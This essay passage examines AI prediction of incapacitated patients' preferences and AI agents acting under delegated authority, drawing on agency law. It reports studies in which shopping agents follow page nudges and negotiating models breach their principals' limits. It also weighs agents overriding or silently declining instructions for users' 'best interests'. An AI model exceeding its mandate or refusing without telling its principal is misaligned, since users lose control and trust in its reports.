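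Annoni argues that if following a prediction were enough to respect an unconscious patient's autonomy, it should be enough for a conscious patient too, and the placebo would be acceptable. He thinks there are better reasons to develop the P4, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. But they reply that a competent patient's current choice takes priority, and that deception undermines it. An unconscious patient has no current choice to undermine. Her doctors should look for an advance directive, a document in which she set out her wishes while she still had capacity. If there isn't one, they should look to the values she held then. Phillips (2014) similarly argues that it would be odd to defer to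 someone's decisions until she loses capacity and then ignore her values altogether.

This reply deals with the placebo, but not with the view that respecting autonomy requires some act by the patient. Earp and colleagues object that this view is too strict, because it would rule out advance directives, broad consent to medical research and emergency treatment of unconscious people. But the first two do involve an act, since the patient signs something, and doctors can justify emergency treatment by the patient's need for it, without claiming that she has chosen it. In a later rejoinder, Annoni insisted on "some specific act of self-determination", and a pattern in old emails doesn't meet that requirement.

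Both sides would use a P4 to inform the decision about S, but not in place of asking someone who can answer. They disagree about what kind of respect following its prediction shows her, which could affect how much weight doctors give the prediction. Suppose the P4 predicts a 90 per cent chance that S would refuse feeding. If following that prediction respects her in the way that following a refusal would, doctors have a strong reason to stop feeding her, even if her husband objects. If the prediction is only evidence of her values, they should weigh it against what he remembers.

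It is more plausible to treat the prediction as evidence. A prediction that astonished everyone who knew S would probably be wrong, whereas a refusal she had signed would be hers even if it astonished them.

Brudney and Lantos would give a patient's values more power than this. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes their view that doctors ought to respect a refusal of life-sustaining treatment only if it fits the beliefs and values the patient has lived by. On that view, doctors could cite a good predictor against a patient who is awake and refusing treatment. Earp and his co-authors reject this use of the P4.

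### Authorising the tool in advance

Funer and Hempeler draw the clearest distinction between inferring what someone prefers and respecting her authority to decide. They give two reasons for ranking an advance directive above even a very accurate prediction. First, a directive is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient actually formed. Second, signing a directive is something the patient herself did. Buchanan and Brock call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", because signing one gives an instruction as well as information.

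Unstable preferences weaken only the first reason. If a patient would have ticked a different box on another form, her directive is weaker evidence of her values, but it is still her instruction, just as Ruth's 3 per cent is still hers.

Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose that patients consent to the P4 while they still have capacity, and check that the resulting living will fits their values. Doctors who followed the P4 would then be honouring the patient's actual choice to rely on it. Similarly, if a patient had appointed her sister to decide for her, the sister's authority would come from the appointment, even if a neighbour could guess the patient's wishes better. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya still think it would probably be wrong to hand decisions over to the P4 completely and without checks.

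Patients could also say which data the model may use, or refuse to have a model at all. The original proposal lists several options for patients who haven't given consent, including asking relatives for permission or not using the tool, but doesn't choose between them.

Another suggestion is to let the P4 draft an advance directive that the patient can correct and sign. This may be its best use, because the patient makes the final decision. But a draft works as a default, and many people don't change defaults. The form should therefore show the alternatives clearly, and perhaps leave the most serious questions blank.

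The obvious alternative is to encourage people to write directives without AI, but Earp and colleagues report that decades of campaigns to do this have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to receive care that matches their goals. A P4 might get more people to complete a directive, but that wouldn't ensure that doctors found it or that it covered the patient's situation.

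### Marchegiani's retriever

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes a tool that only searches for what a patient has said. In her example, Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice recently told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than living like that. Her family would learn more by reading the conversation than by asking a model trained on it, since they could see when she said it, to whom, and whether she was serious. If she never said anything relevant, a P4 would answer using patterns from other people's writing, possibly in Alice's own style.

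The Patient Preference Retriever would search Alice's messages by meaning. It would return her exact words, sorted into passages for and against the treatment, each with its date and a link to the source. Her relatives and doctors would then decide how to interpret them.

The retriever is most useful when the evidence conflicts. Suppose Alice belonged for years to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and often said she agreed. Recently she began to confide doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani argues that a P4 would probably repeat the view that appeared most often. Earp and his co-authors reply to a similar objection that how a P4 balances the evidence depends on technical choices, which developers can test. But the retriever would show Alice's family both views, so they would at least know she was uncertain.

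Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a middle case. Alice might have made hundreds of small remarks about hating to depend on people, none mentioning medicine. Together they could reveal a good deal, and a model might detect the pattern where a search would return only separate remarks. Marchegiani grants that a P4 could be more accurate, but thinks the advantage would have to be large to justify the loss of transparency.

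A retriever also has drawbacks. It could expose an affair or a loss of faith to the relatives Alice hid it from. It has to put one quotation first, which might sway a family that can't decide. And most of what it finds won't be a decision. Marchegiani suggests that a long exchange in which someone concludes that she wants to donate her organs is a genuine act of self-determination. That may be true, but telling a friend what you have concluded is different from instructing a doctor.

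### Learning what people want from their behaviour

Companies already use people's purchases, their clicks and how long they look at something to predict what they want. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reports that the accuracy of such predictions in advertising can exceed 95 per cent in some instances. An advertiser may need to know only what people will buy, but an assistant meant to serve someone's values has to infer what that person cares about from what they do.

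A common method assumes that people choose an option more often the more they value it. If someone buys lemonade with probability *p*, the model sets its value, compared with buying nothing, at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the shopper always buys a can when it is on the upper shelf and never when it is on the lower one:

- If the cans are on the upper shelf for 80 of his 100 visits, he buys 80, and the model gives lemonade a value of about +1.4. It concludes that he likes lemonade.
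- If they are on the upper shelf for only 20 visits, he buys 20, and the value is about −1.4. It concludes that he would rather go without.

The shopper is the same in both cases. Recording more visits would only increase the model's confidence in whichever answer the shop's layout had produced. Recording shelf height would let the model predict every purchase, but not determine which response reflects what he values.

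The reasons for respecting choices can't solve this problem. They explain why nobody should take the can from the shopper, but they don't imply that he values lemonade. An election official has to count a careless vote, but a pollster who wants to know what voters think shouldn't give it as much weight as a considered one. Similarly, a developer who treats every click as a sign of someone's values can't defend this as respect for people's choices.

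An assistant could apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule and draw conclusions only from choices that stay the same across settings. When someone's choices change with the setting, the assistant should record the person's preference as unknown.

A good inference also does not give an assistant authority to act on it. Suppose Ruth has asked for 3 per cent to be taken from her pay, and her assistant infers from her emails that she would be happier with 8. It could mention this once, if she is willing to hear it, but the deduction should follow her instruction. Developers could help by storing what a user has said separately from what the system has guessed, so that the system never mistakes a guess for an instruction.

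### When a prediction can help

The owner of Sugden's seaside café used a forecast to give people more options, and they still ordered for themselves. An assistant could do the same for Ruth by finding out, before she asks, what each rate would mean for her rent.

Predictions can be more useful when nobody can ask the person. S's doctors must either keep feeding her or stop, and an informed guess about her values is better than a stranger's opinion of what is good for her. This matters most for patients with no family or friends to speak for them. The tool should also give an estimate of uncertainty with each prediction, because language models' answers can sound equally confident with or without good evidence.

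If a patient is likely to wake tomorrow and the decision can safely be delayed, her doctors should wait and ask her. She may reject the choice the model predicted. That wouldn't prove the prediction wrong, since her illness may have changed her mind, but her doctors should still do as she says.

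## AI agents acting on delegated authority

Omar's $40-a-month phone plan is about to expire, and he tells his AI agent, a program that can use websites and spend his money, to renew it. Unlike S's doctors, the agent doesn't have to guess what he would say, because he has said it. But the provider also offers a $25 plan. The provider's website lists the $40 plan first, and Omar would renew if he saw that page. Based on his past purchases, the agent predicts an 80 per cent chance that he would pick the $25 plan if it were listed first.

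The agent could renew the current plan, switch to the cheaper one, or tell Omar about the cheaper plan and ask what he wants. The right choice depends on what he has authorised, and lawyers were debating the scope of an agent's authority long before software existed.

### What an agent may do for a principal

The usual reference for American agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It defines an agent as a person who consents to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software isn't a person, so the rules of agency law don't literally bind it, but they are a useful model for how it should behave.

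An agent has actual authority to act if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to. The duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within that authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. The duty of loyalty requires it to act for the principal's benefit. For example, it may not take a commission from a seller unless the principal agrees after learning all the relevant facts.

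The principal keeps control throughout. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment on the Restatement that describes control as the capacity to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end the relationship. Omar can revoke his agent's authority by telling it to stop, even if he earlier agreed not to. The main exception is a power that someone else, such as a lender, holds to protect their own interest. Likewise, Ruth could not easily bind herself to 8 per cent without giving her sister a say.

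An agent's mandate consists of its authority, the limits on that authority and the principal's power to revoke it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking a mandate from switching a system off. Omar can withdraw his agent's authority, but perhaps only the company that runs the agent can stop it from operating.

### Whose entitlement the agent uses

Many companies try to keep AI agents off their websites. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that they usually should not. Applied to Omar, the argument runs:

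1. Omar is entitled to renew his plan on the provider's website.
2. When a principal uses an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate needs no new entitlement of its own. It is the principal's means of using the one he already has.
3. So a provider that blocks Omar's agent blocks Omar.

Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a web browser, which a site shouldn't choose for its visitors. They also consider the objection that websites may forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. But the company behind the agent might have been one, since it may want the data. Pattison and colleagues do say that an agent oversteps its mandate if it collects training data for its developer.

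American courts accept something close to the second step. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, anything an agent does within the scope of its authority is the act of the principal.

If Omar tells his agent to renew his $40 plan and it does, he has renewed his plan. Anyone who cancelled the renewal for his own good would be overriding his choice. If the agent also buys him headphones without being asked, it has not carried out any choice of his, even though he was entitled to buy them himself.

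The argument applies only in part when Omar lets the agent decide. The provider should treat the purchase as his because he authorised the agent to make it. But he chose only to let the agent pick, so he can consistently say that it picked badly, and nobody has to treat the purchase as evidence of his taste.

Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. The comparison works best if the patient appointed the relative. When a hospital turns to the next of kin because the patient appointed nobody, the relative may have authority, but the patient didn't choose to grant it.

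### Renew, switch or ask

Renewing is what Omar asked for. If the $25 plan would have suited him better, he loses up to $180 over a year.

The agent has predicted that Omar would click on something else if the page were different, not that he would be better off on the cheaper plan. As with Ruth's two pension forms, that prediction counts equally against both choices and leaves open which plan is better for him. If there were an 80 per cent chance that he would be better off on the cheaper plan, someone who cared only about results would have reason to switch him, unless a mistake would harm him more than four times as much as a success would help him.

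Neither of two relevant rules of agency law supports switching. Under the first, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. That belief has to follow from what Omar has communicated, and he has communicated a wish to renew. Under the second, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer assent. For example, the agent should stop if the provider has raised the price to $60 or Omar has moved abroad. Here nothing has changed since he gave the instruction, and a page that the provider never published is not a change of circumstances.

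Omar could also have a complaint about the switch even if he likes the cheaper plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users often feel regret when an agent oversteps the authority they meant to give it, even when the task succeeds.

The remaining option is to tell Omar that he could have 5 gigabytes of data for $25 instead of 20 for $40, and ask whether he still wants to renew. He may not have known about the cheaper plan, and the decision stays with him. The reason to mention the plan is its price, so a good human assistant would mention it even without any prediction about page layouts.

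But Omar delegated the renewal to save himself trouble, and an agent that queried every instruction would defeat that purpose. His answer may also depend on which plan the message mentions first, because the agent now chooses how to present the options, as the page's designer did. The agent should put both prices and both data allowances in one short message, and not raise the subject again once he has answered. If the plan expires in ten minutes and Omar is asleep, the agent should renew it and tell him in the morning, because losing his phone number would be much worse than paying an extra $15.

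### "Pick a plan for me"

Suppose Omar had said "Pick a plan for me" instead. He would have left the choice to the agent, and either plan would be within its mandate. The agent would be allowed to use predictions about him, because he would have asked it to work out what suits him.

The 80 per cent figure is still a poor guide. Omar would choose one plan on one page and probably the other plan on a different page, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank them. The agent should look for steadier evidence, such as his data use. If he has used less than 4 gigabytes in every month of the past year, he is unlikely to miss the larger allowance, and the $25 plan is better for him. If his use varies between 3 and 12 gigabytes, his records don't show which plan is better, and the agent could ask how much he minds running out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses training agents to be uncertain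 about their principals' goals, so that they are more likely to ask.

Omar's five-word instruction also leaves much of the agent's authority unspecified. Agency law fills such gaps with implied authority, which Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Open Casebook, a site with teaching materials for law students, gives the example of asking someone to repair your brakes. You needn't approve the size of socket he uses, but you haven't authorised him to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology. Implied authority can also depend on urgency. In an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, an agent with an urgent delivery and no instructions about couriers probably has implied authority to pay for an expensive one. Omar's agent may presumably accept the provider's standard terms,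 but it should not sign him up for a two-year contract with a new phone.

### How web pages sway shopping agents

Experiments suggest that an agent with discretion may be swayed by page layouts as easily as Omar is, even though it can read every page in full and doesn't get bored. Delegating to it may therefore not protect him from his own sensitivity to layout.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,600 agents shopped in an imitation online supermarket. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent bought six products, choosing each one from a pair. In one version of the shop, one product in each pair was preselected. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the favoured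 one for half of the agents, so if the page design had no effect, agents would choose the favoured product about 50 per cent of the time.

More reasoning made the agents slightly less likely to keep a preselected product but slightly more likely to choose one labelled as popular. They kept the preselected product 92 per cent of the time with reasoning switched off and 86 per cent of the time when set to reason at length. They chose the labelled product even more often, 96 and 98 per cent of the time respectively.

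Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, then adapted the experiment for decision models, a new kind of AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. The three models they tested kept the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9 per cent of choices and took the labelled one in 75 to 96 per cent. A whole shopping trip took about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, so companies have a good reason to use such models for routine purchases. (The instructions and software differed slightly between the two experiments, so small differences in the figures may not mean much.)

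Following the label could be sensible if it is true. A shopper who knows nothing about two loaves may as well buy the one that other customers liked. A preselected box is a much weaker reason to buy something. Halimeh and colleagues told their agents only to select "your preferred product" in each category for a meal with friends. The agents knew nothing about what the user liked, so the results apply to requests like "Pick a plan for me" and not to ones like "Renew my $40 plan". When the user's instructions leave a choice open, the design of the page can almost entirely determine what the agent picks.

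In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money this might cost a user. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the model recommended it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six kinds of addition won at least 95 per cent of choices, but their value ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent of the price. One of the largest effects came from wording alone. Models preferred a product that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep to one that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, though both descriptions state the same fact. For GPT-4o, an older model, the more positive wording was worth about 22 per cent of the price. At that rate, Omar's provider could charge almost $49 for a plan no better than a rival's $40 one before his agent became as likely to pick the rival.

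The order of the options also affects what agents choose, though the size of the effect varies widely. The models that Buecheler and colleagues tested chose the first option in about 56 per cent of trials. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), one small model choosing a software tool picked a plainly described one 86 per cent of the time when it was listed first and 8 per cent when it was listed second. When Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, told a shopping agent to ignore position, the advantage of the top row shrank by only about a third.

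These figures don't reliably carry over from one agent to another. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) concludes that a model has no fixed tendency to follow defaults, because how often it follows them also depends on the wording of the task and the software around the model. Still, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which agents were swayed more than people were by designs meant for people. Someone who delegates a purchase to an agent because he knows page layouts sway him could therefore end up worse off.

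### Correcting the agent

None of the reasons for respecting the shopper's purchase apply when a web page sways an agent's choice. The shopper was spending his own money to quench his own thirst, whereas Omar's agent is spending Omar's money on a phone plan for Omar. If a preselected box decides which plan he gets, Sugden's reason for respecting a choice doesn't apply, because the want it satisfied wasn't Omar's. Mill's doesn't apply either, because Omar got no practice in choosing. And Omar authorised the agent to find him a suitable plan, not to accept whatever box the provider had ticked.

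People could object to arbitrary choices an AI agent made on their behalf even if AI systems could recognise people's authority, or deserved respect themselves. A human lawyer has dignity, and nobody should interfere if she orders the first thing on a lunch menu. But her client can complain if she hires an expert witness because his name came first in a directory, since she made that choice on the client's behalf.

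Correcting the agent is therefore not paternalistic. Its developer could make it compare the plans several times, in different orders, with plain descriptions and nothing preselected. If it picks the same plan every time, the order at least isn't determining its choice. If its pick changes, the agent should go back to Omar's records or ask him. Reshuffling the page until Omar's own answers agreed would be an imposition, because he has a claim to be left alone that the agent lacks.

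Asking for approval at the end is a limited safeguard. According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), Amazon's Buy for Me asks customers to confirm the order details before its AI completes a purchase for them. Customers should then be able to catch a wrong size or address. But if the confirmation page shows only the product that the agent picked, that product becomes the default, and customers can't compare it with the ones that the agent passed over.

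### Mill's automatons and what people want to delegate

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted human beings of his own day for them. Human nature, he says, is like "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides". Mill's automatons take over people's work, but an AI agent that picks a plan takes over some of the choosing through which Mill thought people grow.

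When Omar tells his agent to renew, he has made the choice himself and only avoids filling in a form. If he tells it to pick for him, he loses a little practice in comparing prices, but he may gain an evening for something that develops him more. Mill would worry much more about a man who let an agent pick his newspapers, friends and job, even if it picked well. That man still chooses to delegate, and setting limits and checking the results takes judgement. But if he never compares options himself, he will probably get worse at telling whether his agent has compared them properly.

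Many people seem to want AI systems to do part of a task rather than all or none of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Each person considered nine tasks from a list of 45. They wanted the system to do the entire task in 15 per cent of their answers, and none of it in 16 per cent. Full automation was most popular for communication tasks, where it made up 25 per cent of answers. For mental health and emotional support, 32 per cent of answers were "none".

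People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted only slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.08 points less desired automation on a five-point scale, while each extra point of trust in the AI agent was associated with 0.47 points more.

Wheeler and colleagues also say that participants often wanted to make the final decision themselves. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". "Often" is a little strong, since only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a final say. Other participants may have assumed they would have the final say, since two-thirds of the answers asked for some form of help or collaboration.

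Even an AI system that shares someone's values may not have their permission to act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers, one of which consistently recommended what the person's own values favoured, and for matching reasons. Participants rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when considering whom to consult about a new task, but 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

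Participants in both studies answered questions about imaginary tasks, and neither study measured what people lose by delegating. For Sugden, the important thing to know is what people want. Mill knew that many people like to conform, and he would not have used a survey to decide how much choosing is good for them.

### Obedience and best interests

An agent may also exceed the authority Omar gave it in order to protect him. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that AI systems designed to seem like personal advisers should have a fiduciary duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for their clients. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and stop prolonging conversations against the user's interests. They might also refuse some requests.

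Erickson considers the objection that such a system would override people's choices, for example by refusing to recommend a vape to someone who asks for one. Erickson replies that it could give the information with a warning and refuse only in egregious cases. Whether to prevent a harm might depend on how severe and likely it is, and on whether it affects other people.

This is a moderate proposal, but the idea of best interests covers relationships in which choices carry very different weight. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include parents, who may overrule a small child, and lawyers, who usually advise an adult client and then follow instructions. An agent modelled on a parent would switch Omar to the $25 plan as soon as it was confident enough that the plan suited him. Agency law imposes loyalty and obedience together, so good intentions don't excuse an agent that ignores a lawful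 instruction. Loyalty limits how an agent may use its discretion, as it does in Kolt's account, but doesn't give the agent more discretion.

Suppose the provider pays the developer of Omar's agent $5 for every $40 plan it sells. If Omar says "Pick a plan for me" and the agent picks the $40 plan because of the commission, it has stayed within its mandate but been disloyal to him. If Omar tells it to renew, it should, but he has to know about the commission and agree to it.

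An agent can also refuse a request without overriding the person's choice. If Omar asked his agent to buy something dangerous, it could decline, as Kant would let any helper do, and Omar could still buy it himself. But the agent would have to tell him promptly that it had declined. If it didn't renew his phone plan and didn't tell him, he could lose his number while believing it had done as he asked.

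Many current models can't be relied on to keep to a mandate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models by having them negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. Of the agreements they reached, 48 per cent breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for the most faithful model to 96 per cent for one of the least faithful. In some negotiations the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13 per cent of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. A comparable failure would be Omar typing "Actually, nothing over $30" and the agent still paying $40.

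Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with extended reasoning off or set low, so the strongest systems may well do better. The tasks were feasible, since a simple rule-based program reached the right outcome without a breach in 92 per cent of them.

Omar can revoke a mandate or correct a mistake only if he notices that something has gone wrong. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail, and the users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. An agent should therefore keep a record of what it bought, what it passed over and which instruction it was following.

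### Limits that other people set

Omar can't give his agent more authority than he has himself. The agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and Omar has to do some things in person, such as taking his driving test, however clear his instructions are. Under the American Law Institute's rule, if an act can't be delegated, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's.

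Pattison and colleagues accept further limits. A website may restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or keep its servers running, and a support group may want to admit only humans. They think such restrictions should respond to evidence of a real risk and be no broader than necessary. A company that blocks agents to make it harder for customers to leave would fail this test.

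As of July 2026, American law was less favourable to users. Pattison and colleagues report that a standard was emerging from a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, this standard is right because the website belongs to the company, just as the can belonged to the shopkeeper. Sugden's approach gives more support to Pattison and colleagues. Customers have more opportunities if they can shop through an agent as well as in person, so citizens might reasonably want a law that keeps websites open to agents.

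Other people's interests also limit what Omar can undo. Suppose he revokes his agent's authority at noon, but a fault causes the agent to renew the plan at one o'clock. The provider has dealt with this agent before at Omar's request and has not heard about the revocation, so it may reasonably believe that the agent still acts for him. Under agency law, the agent has apparent authority for as long as the provider reasonably believes this. Omar may therefore have to pay the provider and take his complaint to the company that runs the agent.
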